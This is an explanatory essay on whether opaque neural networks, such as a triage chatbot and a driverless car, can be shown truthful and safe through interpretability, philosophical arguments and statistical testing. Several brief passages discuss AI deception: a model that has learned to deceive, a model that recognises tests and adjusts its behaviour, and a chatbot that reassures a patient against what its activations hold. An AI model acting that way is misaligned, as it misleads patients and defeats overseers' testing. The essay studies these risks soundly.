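# Whether AI systems whose reasoning cannot be traced can be shown to be truthful and safe

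## The claim and its terms

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a typed question, into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of stored numbers. Programmers write a training procedure that gradually adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a large collection of examples, rather than choosing each number themselves. Neural networks now help to read medical images, steer cars and run the chatbots that many people consult.

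An AI system is usually called opaque if people cannot follow or understand the steps from input to output, even with full access to the system. The developers of a large network, for example, can print out every number in it and still fail to explain why it produced a particular answer. Some conclude that nobody can ever certify such a system as truthful or safe enough for medical diagnosis or driving. Others reply that testing its behaviour is enough, as it is for drugs and human experts.

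Two imaginary systems illustrate the dispute. One is a triage chatbot that advises people, based on the symptoms they type in, to go to an emergency department, book an appointment or rest at home. The other is a driverless car whose neural networks turn camera images and other sensor readings into steering and braking decisions.

### How a network computes an answer

Suppose a patient types "tight chest since this morning" into the chatbot. Software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. Within a layer, each small unit, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. For example, with inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. A common rule keeps positive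 sums and turns negative ones into zero, so this neuron passes on 1.6. Researchers call these intermediate results activations.

Language models also mix information between tokens, so "tight" affects what later layers do with "chest". The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. In the car, the input numbers come from sensors and the output may be a list of nearby objects or a planned path, but the kind of arithmetic is the same.

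Anyone who holds the weights can repeat this calculation and check every multiplication, but the weights are unlabelled. In ordinary software, a programmer can point to the line that makes the program recommend a doctor when a temperature passes 39 degrees. A network has no such line, and its individual neurons are seldom a substitute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to human readers. One reason is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

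The connections are hard to read for a similar reason. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines a single-layer network, far smaller than any commercial model. It describes "interference weights", which link parts of a network in ways that do not help its performance or even harm it. Two parts that never act together on real text can still have a large weight between them, so someone who read the weights like program code would infer a connection that plays no useful role.

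### The worry, and the charge that it is an excuse

A leading statement of the worry is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The essay compares AI systems to plants, because developers set the conditions for growth but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose certain words or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Developers therefore cannot fully set limits on its behaviour, and Amodei gives this as a reason safety-critical industries often do not use such models.

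Amodei also argues that if a model had learned to deceive, its outward behaviour would be poor evidence of whether it was deceptive, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way of finding terrorists. The essay proposes something like an MRI scan for AI, which would look inside a model and reveal most of its faults. Amodei bet on reaching this within five to ten years and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The essay also says that the company hoped to gain a commercial advantage from this research. Amodei did not argue that every opaque system is unfit for use, and Anthropic itself sells opaque systems.

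*The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) responds to Amodei by name. Salvaggio, a fellow at the publication Tech Policy Press, accepts Amodei's description of the inner workings of AI systems but objects to how the industry uses the phrase "black box". Salvaggio argues that talk of mystery makes the products seem more impressive and draws attention away from things companies could simply disclose, such as their training data and the standing instructions they give a model.

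Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026) makes a similar case from law. Its example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one patient in 500 appealed, and about nine in ten of the appealed denials were reversed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is not an error rate for all denials. It was still a good reason to investigate, and calculating it did not require tracing the tool's computation. The company fought disclosure for years, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents.

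The nH Predict case is mainly one of secrecy, in which somebody chooses to withhold information. The right response to secrecy is disclosure, or close scrutiny of the reasons against disclosure.

Lack of access is a different obstacle, in which the information exists but the person who has to judge the system cannot reach it or use it. A hospital that rents the triage chatbot over the internet may see only the text that goes in and comes out. Cofone also describes a literacy gap. A patient's lawyer, for example, might have the full documentation but not know enough statistics to understand it. Independent auditors and expert witnesses can help with the literacy gap. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, therefore treat opacity as dependent on the setting and on who is using the system.

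Opacity in the strict sense is the complexity that remains even after full disclosure to the best-trained expert. If the chatbot's developer published the training data and every instruction, nobody could work out from them why it told one particular patient to stay at home. Calling this complexity an excuse does not remove it, but it is no reason to withhold error rates.

Whether "never" is justified depends on how deep the complexity goes. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* quotes a 2009 definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for knowledge of it, so opacity of this kind can end. Following Humphreys, Boge and Paul Grünke distinguished three grades. A process is opaque to people who do not know all those elements, essentially opaque to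 people who cannot know them all, and fundamentally opaque, a grade they added, if no one can know them all. The claim that nobody will ever trace these systems requires fundamental opacity, but failure to trace them so far establishes only the first grade.

### The argument in four steps

The case against certification runs as follows.

1. Nobody can trace the reasoning of a large neural network from input to output.
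2. So people can check only its behaviour.
3. Any such check covers a finite sample of inputs.
4. So nobody can guarantee that the network is truthful or safe.

The extent to which step 1 is true is disputed, since researchers can partly trace some computations. Step 2 is more doubtful, because it does not follow from step 1. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can detect that information is present without anyone following the whole calculation. This partial inspection is weaker than a full trace, but it examines more than the model's behaviour.

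Hardly anyone disputes step 3. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about 10 to the power of 24,082 forms, and a car's cameras produce far larger images. How much a sample of inputs reveals about the rest depends on how the testers drew it and on whether the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give the same results on every test while one of them relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere, and that some models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. The move to step 4 is also disputed, and whether it holds depends largely on what counts as a guarantee.

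### How far tracing had come by late 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find the features and computing steps inside a trained network. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, and a circuit is a group of features that interact to produce a result. In a simple example from Amodei's essay, a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates one for "Texas", which then combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". By the time of the essay, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at 3% or less.

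In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe real progress since the field's early days but also large gaps. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one token, but a reply from the triage chatbot might contain hundreds. An explanation may also identify one pathway that contributes to an answer and miss others. Some methods also require training a simpler network to imitate the model's internal calculations. This can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion weights, and Barez and colleagues call it intractable for the far larger frontier models.

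The stand-in may also reach the same outputs as the original by different steps, so failing to find a mechanism for deception in the stand-in does not show that the original has none. This is perhaps the most awkward gap for someone hoping to certify a system, because a certificate of safety is largely a claim that something harmful is absent.

Barez and colleagues regard the difficulties of mechanistic analysis as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. They also mention recent doubts about whether every meaningful computation in a network can be described faithfully in human language. It therefore remains unproved whether reasoning that cannot be traced now could ever be traced.

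Two of the best-known research teams have changed their aims. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December 2026, away from trying to fully understand a network's mechanisms. Lindsey's reasons include urgency, because as models improve, more of their work is missing from their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. Step 1 was therefore true of a frontier model as a whole at the end of 2026, and is false only if it means that researchers can trace nothing.

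### Truthfulness, honesty and accuracy

A guarantee also has to specify the property it covers. Truthfulness means saying only what is true, while honesty means saying only what one believes. Accuracy is the share of a set of questions that a system answers correctly.

Suppose the triage chatbot has learned from its training text the false rule that a heart attack always causes chest pain. A woman who is having a heart attack reports nausea and an aching jaw, and the chatbot tells her that she is not having one. The reply is untruthful, but it is honest in the only sense that clearly applies to a machine, because it matches the information in the network's activations. The chatbot may also be accurate on 98 of 100 test cases if nearly all the heart-attack patients in the test had chest pain.

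If instead the activations did carry the information that her symptoms pointed to a heart attack, and the chatbot reassured her anyway, she is in the same danger, but the fault is dishonesty, and teaching the model more medicine would not fix it. An examiner who knows the right answers can find the false statement from the outputs alone, but telling dishonesty from ignorance may require looking inside the model. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a passage quoted in Lockwood's published reading notes, that internal inspection could in principle show whether a model's statement contradicts what it believes.

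Safety is a separate property from truth. "Most headaches are harmless" is true, but it is a dangerous thing to tell someone who is having a stroke. A self-driving car makes no statements to its passengers about most of what it does, so for driving the question is almost entirely about safety.

### Guarantee and assurance

A guarantee is either a proof or an upper limit on failures under given conditions, stated with a level of confidence. For the car, a proof might have to cover every possible camera image that contains a pedestrian. Nobody has mathematically defined which arrangements of pixels those are, so it is hard even to state what the proof should prove.

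A bound is easier to state. With figures invented for illustration, the chatbot's might read: among adults who describe their symptoms in English to this version of the service, it sends home fewer than one in 10,000 of those who need emergency care, with 95% confidence. A guarantee of truthfulness would need a separate limit on false statements and an agreed way to decide which statements are false. The car's bound might read: on the mapped roads of one city, below 60 kilometres an hour and without snow, it causes fewer than one death per 200 million kilometres, with 95% confidence. Each bound specifies the conditions, the failure, the rate and the confidence. The car's guarantee no longer applies if the car is used in a snowy city or its network's weights change.

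If "guarantee" means proof that no failure will ever occur, step 4 is right about today's triage chatbots and driverless cars, and equally right about doctors and human drivers. If a statistical bound counts as a guarantee, step 4 is too strong, because testers can support a bound with a finite sample drawn from the conditions of use. The remaining questions are how low a bound testers can feasibly demonstrate and whether those conditions will stay the same.

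Many people draw the stronger conclusion that there can be no adequate assurance either, meaning justified confidence, short of proof, that a system is good enough for a particular use. That conclusion requires another premise, that only a guarantee can justify relying on a system. Defenders of trust without explanation reject this premise, and they have a good example in AlphaFold 2, an opaque network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has produced more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data show that a high fraction of them are highly accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to say that this record justifies belief in the network's next prediction.

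A wrong protein shape, though, will usually waste a laboratory's time, while a wrong answer from the triage chatbot can kill someone. Barez and colleagues would generally let developers deploy AI services without fully understanding how they work, provided the services meet rigorously defined, pragmatic thresholds, but they make an exception for special cases such as high-stakes domains. Diagnosis and driving are both high-stakes domains, so a general defence of good-enough testing does not establish that such testing is sufficient for either.

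## Philosophical arguments over whether trust needs an explanation

Arguments for treating high-stakes uses differently often start from what people expect of human experts. In 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout described a doctor consulting a specialist. The doctor may ask whether the specialist considered some factor, or how much one finding affected the conclusion, and expects an answer based on sound medical principles. Swartout held that a program that gives medical advice should likewise show that its advice is reasonable according to those principles.

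The philosopher Alex John London noted in 2019 that such an answer draws on two kinds of knowledge: a model of what causes what, and principles for acting on it. The triage chatbot, for example, would need to represent that a blocked artery can make the chest feel tight and that an adviser should rule out the most dangerous cause first, but nobody writes a causal model of medicine into a neural network. Structural engineers usually meet this standard, since they can calculate how a bridge will behave under load and explain to a town council why one pillar has to stay where it is.

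### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London replied that doctors know far less than engineers about the causes they work with. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. Plausible theories also often fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there.

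A persuasive theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Anyone could follow the reasoning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. The case shows that a plausible explanation cannot replace a test, though an explanation may still add something once the test results are in.

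London also argues that insisting on explanations can do harm when it means using a less accurate model. In a hypothetical screening programme, 1,000 people have cancer. An opaque model with a sensitivity of 95% misses 50 of them, and a simpler model with a sensitivity of 90% misses 100. Anyone who insists on the simpler model should be able to say what benefit outweighs 50 more missed cancers. London called a blanket preference for simpler models, without such a benefit, "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote this phrase in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* and try to use it against his argument.

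London argued that regulators should confine each system to the tasks for which someone has validated its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, rather than allow general use because of a high test score. London applied this rule even to a much-discussed pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. London also argued that developers should compare a system with ordinary care in trials that measure patient outcomes.

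### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, recounts a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking an AI-produced cancer treatment that had a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a phase 3 trial, if no human understood how the AI had found it. Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it.

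The critics are probably right about that patient, but the example assumes evidence from a phase 3 trial, which measures what a treatment does to people who take it. A diagnostic model that has only matched doctors' labels on stored images has passed a much weaker test, because nobody has yet seen whether patients do better when their doctors use it. The comparison with aspirin therefore supports trusting opaque systems mainly when they have been through similar trials.

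Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out two differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new information, although a developer can prevent this by freezing the weights. Aspirin's mechanism is also a fact of nature, whereas how an algorithm works depends on people, so a hospital can ask a developer for a more understandable model.

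### Reliability as a ground for belief

People rely on unexplained treatments, but this does not settle what justifies their reliance. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) propose an answer called computational reliabilism. It adapts a theory of knowledge, associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that says a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone who reads the time from a good clock is justified in believing it, even without knowing how the clock works.

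Durán and Jongsma's example is "dose-AI", an imaginary opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in trusting a given dose if the system is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. The formal statement comes from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations. If T stands for "the next set of results is trustworthy", it can be written as:

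P(T, given a reliable system) > P(T, given an unreliable process that was right before by luck)

The inequality separates a reliable system from a lucky one, but it sets no minimum for the left-hand side, so a system could satisfy it and still get one dose in five wrong.

Nobody can observe reliability directly, so the theory relies on four indicators of it:

- Verification and validation. Verification compares the system's calculations with solutions that are already known, and validation compares its results with experimental data. For dose-AI, the data might be records of how earlier patients responded to their doses.
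- Robustness analysis. Researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact, caused for instance by a poor simplification.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn from failures such as the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
- Expert knowledge. Specialists judge whether the system and its results make sense, and in medicine Durán and Jongsma want them to remain at the centre of decisions.

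None of these requires anyone to follow the computation. Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations often fail to provide the trust people want from them. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier reports a melanoma, and a second program produces a heat map showing which parts of the mole led to that report. The doctor now has to ask why the second program's account is correct. If that program is opaque too, the doctor faces the same problem again. This objection has force against explanations that developers add afterwards, but much less against a model simple enough for the doctor to read directly, because the doctor doesn't need a second program to explain it.

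A system can be accurate on a test without being reliable in this sense. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUROC of 95.4%. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still argues that nobody is justified in believing its results, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection to any accepted knowledge about them.

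Durán accordingly sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts and theories, and acceptance by the relevant communities after debate and replication. The face classifier does well only on technical performance. This makes the theory stricter, but it also brings back part of Swartout's demand, because somebody now has to judge whether a system fits with what is known about its subject. London's history of medicine shows that such judgements can be wrong, since the surgeons who favoured radical mastectomy also thought their practice fitted with what was known.

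Durán adds that a system may be reliable only in some settings, as hospitals found with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnoses. Durán also says the theory can provide some assurance, but no "absolute assurances".

### The closed factory

Véliz and colleagues accept much of this, but ask what happens to a reliable system when the world changes. In their example, a toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one postcode. When a scan is unclear, an algorithm correctly gives patients from that postcode a more serious diagnosis. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm may keep giving the more serious diagnosis. Some patients would then have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them.

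This is a distribution shift, and it would be hard to notice. A surgeon who has removed a tumour cannot observe what it would have done if left alone, so unnecessary operations may look like successes. Véliz and colleagues hold that only randomised controlled trials would expose the overtreatment, and that Durán and Jongsma's indicators would not. That may be too strong. A fresh comparison with pathologists' independent judgements could reveal part of the error, but not all of it, because pathologists cannot always tell which tumours would have stayed harmless.

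An explanation can also alert people to changes that might affect an algorithm's accuracy, which a good record cannot do. In this example, people who knew that the algorithm used the postcode would know that the factory's closure mattered, while those who knew only its past accuracy would have no particular reason to test it again that year.

Véliz and colleagues raise two further worries. The first is that clinicians may trust an algorithm too much, a tendency known as automation complacency. Being able to retrace a recommendation might give some protection, but they present this as an open empirical question. The second is that an opaque system may hide value judgements. If it recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient may be unable to find out whether the recommendation prioritises a longer life over less pain.

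Durán and Jongsma distinguish believing a result from acting on it. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, some doctors will give antibiotics at once and others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first. To account for patients' values, Durán and Jongsma suggest that a system should offer several ranked treatments, with their risks, for doctor and patient to discuss. This helps, although any ranking still depends on some view of what counts as better.

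Their published reply, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), does not address the factory directly. It says that people can add indicators and rank them, and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. It also says that physicians should understand the data that go into a system, judge whether its outputs are reasonable and watch for decline in their own skills. One could build an answer from these pieces by making recent local validation an indicator and teaching physicians to look out for inputs such as postcodes, but that answer would depend on knowing something about how the system works, which Durán and Jongsma had hoped would be unnecessary.

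Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that reliability belongs to the person and the computer together. If a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while an experienced operator knows the system's limits and looks again. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another.

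Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes, which would fill the gap left by the inequality. Most users cannot assess that rate themselves, so they need independent certifiers, who in turn need a list of the main design choices, foreseeable problems and countermeasures. On this account, people can sometimes do without a full explanation of a system, but they still need some information about its internal workings.

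### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people often don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. As Hatherley and colleagues describe her position, nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model can match its accuracy. Rudin favors models that people can understand from the start, and objects to explanations added afterwards because they only approximate what the original model does.

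A risk score is the easiest kind of model to trace. A hypothetical score might add two points for age over 75, one for diabetes and three for an earlier heart attack, and anyone with four or more points would see a specialist. A doctor can work out the total, see which factor mattered most and notice if someone has entered the wrong age. Rudin argues that simple models can perform about as well as deep networks when data are structured and have meaningful features, as medical data often do. Interpretability can also increase accuracy, because understanding the results may help people clean the data and improve the next version.

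This reasoning applies less easily to the triage chatbot. Its input is free text, and the meaning of a word such as "tight" depends on the words around it, so its designers cannot list a few dozen features in advance and assign points to each. Nobody has yet built a readable model with the general language ability of the large opaque ones. Camera images raise a similar difficulty, but in a later article Rudin and Joanna Radin pointed to image-recognition networks that stayed nearly as accurate after researchers added interpretability constraints. They also thought it might always be possible to build an interpretable model, though no one has shown this for language models.

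London warned that even readable models can mislead. A points system shows which facts are associated with a bad outcome, not which facts cause it, so a reader who understands the arithmetic may wrongly conclude that changing one of the facts would help the patient.

Hatherley and colleagues, philosophers at Monash University, defend interpretability on different grounds. They argue that a diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it properly, so the most accurate model does not necessarily lead to the best health outcomes. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among users who have expertise of their own, who have seen the system make a mistake, or who find it opaque. Hatherley and colleagues do not claim that doctors should refuse all opaque systems.

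A hypothetical example shows how this could reverse London's conclusion. Suppose an opaque model detects 95% of the cancers that doctors would otherwise miss, but doctors act on only 80% of its correct alerts. Patients then benefit in 76% of these cases. If a readable model detects 90% and doctors act on 90% of its correct alerts, patients benefit in 81%. The opaque model would still help more patients if the difference in how often doctors act on the alerts were small enough.

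Accuracy also matters less for some purposes. Hatherley and colleagues quote an interview study in which some medical staff wanted a system only to direct a pathologist's attention to suspicious areas, and said it did not have to be very accurate. They conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy can be a lethal prejudice. Their argument establishes that this is possible, but trials are needed to find out how often it happens. The argument is also in some tension with the worry about automation complacency, because Véliz and colleagues hope that explanations will make doctors less trusting, while Hatherley and colleagues hope that they will make doctors more willing to follow good advice.

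### Trust from behaviour alone

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defends the opposite extreme, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, treats an AI system as a tool that turns inputs into outputs. To trust it is to expect that it will fulfil a "contract", which specifies the tasks, the kind of data and what counts as success. The degree of trust is then a conditional probability:

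P(the model fulfils the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour)

Shen uses the term "behaviour certificate" for a piece of evidence together with the conclusion it supports. One certificate might record how often a model errs on new data. Another might record that the model misclassifies a photograph after it is rotated, having classified the original correctly, which shows that it will probably fail on other rotated photographs. Internal inspection can also supply certificates. If researchers find that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by looking for spoons, they can predict that it will fail when a spoon appears without sauce.

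Shen argues that interpretability is not necessary because the contract concerns only behaviour, and anyone who can run the model at will can examine its behaviour on any task or data. Shen also argues that interpretability is not sufficient, comparing it to theoretical arguments for a drug, which regulators do not accept in place of trials. Programmers likewise run complex software before they trust it, even if they have read every line.

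The comparison with drugs is persuasive, but the argument about necessity depends on what "at will" means. Even with unlimited access, testers can try only a sample of inputs. Shen admits that establishing trust this way can take enormous effort, and that interpretability can reduce the data needed. When testers have no samples from the conditions of use, they also have to infer how the model will behave there from how it behaves elsewhere. Knowing about the spoons would make that inference much safer. So Shen shows that trust without explanation is possible in principle, but leaves open whether testers can gather enough evidence for a particular use.

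### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people often hold algorithms to a standard no human meets. A loan officer may be influenced by an applicant's clothes and then sincerely give a financial reason for the decision. People are often mistaken about why they made a decision, and the reasons they invent afterwards hide the mistake. Young (2022) describes research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think algorithms trouble people more than human decision-makers do because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

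Zerilli and colleagues support some legal right to explanations, but they object to demands for a system's inner workings when judges and officials only have to give ordinary reasons. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that trust always requires a full trace. If it did, no patient could trust a doctor, since nobody can trace the brain activity behind a diagnosis.

The argument that human reasoning is opaque too is weaker against someone who thinks that the two kinds of opacity carry different risks. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI systems may be as transparent as people, but argues that the hidden processes in people are more stable, more uniform and safer, because human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, while developers build AI systems quickly, from different data and for different goals. One of Hill's examples is an AI that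 turns the universe into paper clips, though Hill accepts that some readers will doubt such dangers. Another, closer to present practice, is that an algorithm may discriminate in new ways that people do not know to look for. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms, but only for two kinds of situation.

Part of the difference lies in how errors combine. Zerilli and colleagues mention that public bodies use committees, juries and appeal courts to reduce the "noisiness" of individual judgement. If three doctors each make the wrong diagnosis in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The true figure would be higher because real doctors share textbooks and training, so their errors overlap. Shen notes that a model given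 the same input and the same random settings produces the same output anywhere and at any time. If that model is wrong in 10% of cases, a majority of three copies run this way will also be wrong in 10%. A fault in the triage chatbot could therefore mislead patients at every hospital that uses it.

Copying also has an advantage, because once someone finds the fault in the chatbot, its developer can correct every copy. A hospital that finds a bad habit in one doctor has to retrain that doctor and may never learn who else has it. London pointed out that people can measure and improve a computer system more easily than an expert's judgement.

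Examiners are also more familiar with people than with neural networks. A doctor who can diagnose a rare heart condition can almost certainly recognise a broken arm, and examiners rely on such patterns when they judge a candidate from a few hundred questions. Licensing and supervision provide further checks on doctors. A network that does well on the same questions may have used a shortcut that no human candidate would think of, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle cases outside the exam. Hill infers that AI systems should be more transparent than people. The same facts could equally justify testing AI systems on many more cases than any doctor faces, provided that testers can collect enough.

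## The statistics of testing

The number of test cases needed depends mainly on how rare failures must be. Suppose a hospital wants to show that its triage chatbot gives harmful answers to fewer than one in 10,000 messages. Testers give the chatbot a random sample of patients' messages, and doctors mark any harmful answers. The hospital then needs to know how many harmless answers in a row would be convincing.

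### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the chatbot gives a harmful answer to a random message. The probability of a harmless answer is then 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the probability of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run becomes less likely as p grows, so testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

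Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Testers need 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below about 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000.

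The 95% confidence level describes the test method. If the chatbot's true rate of harmful answers were one in 10,000 or worse, 30,000 trials would produce no harmful answers at most one time in 20. The testers would need about 46,000 clean trials for 99% confidence, or about 47,000 trials for 95% confidence if they allowed one harmful answer.

These numbers are manageable. A doctor who takes two minutes per answer can check 30,000 answers in 1,000 hours. The formula does not include the number of possible messages, so a random sample supports the same bound however many messages go untested. The bound also does not depend on whether anyone understands how the chatbot works.

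### Failures too rare to test for

The same formula gives much larger numbers for cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

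That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars are really 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence. For a 5% improvement, it would have to drive 215 billion miles. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes over time. In the United States, it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

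Aircraft software has to meet an even stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

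The table applies the rule of three to several kinds of failure at 95% confidence. The road figures are from Kalra and Paddock.

| Failure | Rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chatbot answer | 1 in 10,000 answers | 30,000 answers |
| Reported car crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Reported injury on the road | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
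| Death on the road | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Catastrophic failure of aircraft software | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Whatever distance driverless fleets cover, it will therefore be stronger evidence about crashes and injuries than about deaths.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to find and fix bugs, fit a curve to how quickly the software improves, and extrapolate. They tried this with data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

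The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to observe the combined system for as long as they would a single program.

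Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no earlier information should expect after software has run for t hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is:

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for the next 1,000. The rule of three is consistent with this, because it does not exclude a failure rate just below 3/n, which would make a failure likely in another n trials.

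These results concern extreme reliability and leave room for more modest claims. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. The triage chatbot is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini added that where people already fail often, as in surgery, a moderately dependable machine might reduce the risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. They had meant only that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

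### Conditions for the bound to hold

The derivation depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the testers save effort by collecting 300 real messages and having a program reword each one 100 times. If the chatbot handles every version of a message the same way, the resulting 30,000 messages amount to only 300 independent trials. The true bound is then 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% the testers would report. A car that drives the same few streets every day raises a similar problem.

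The test inputs also have to represent the inputs the system will receive in use. Suppose 5% of patients write in slang, the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of their messages, and the test contains no slang. The chatbot could pass easily and still harm one patient in 2,000 in service, five times the rate the test appeared to rule out. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that software is reliable only in relation to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use a measurement from one environment to predict reliability in another. Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that using a system haphazardly does not produce a random sample of its future inputs.

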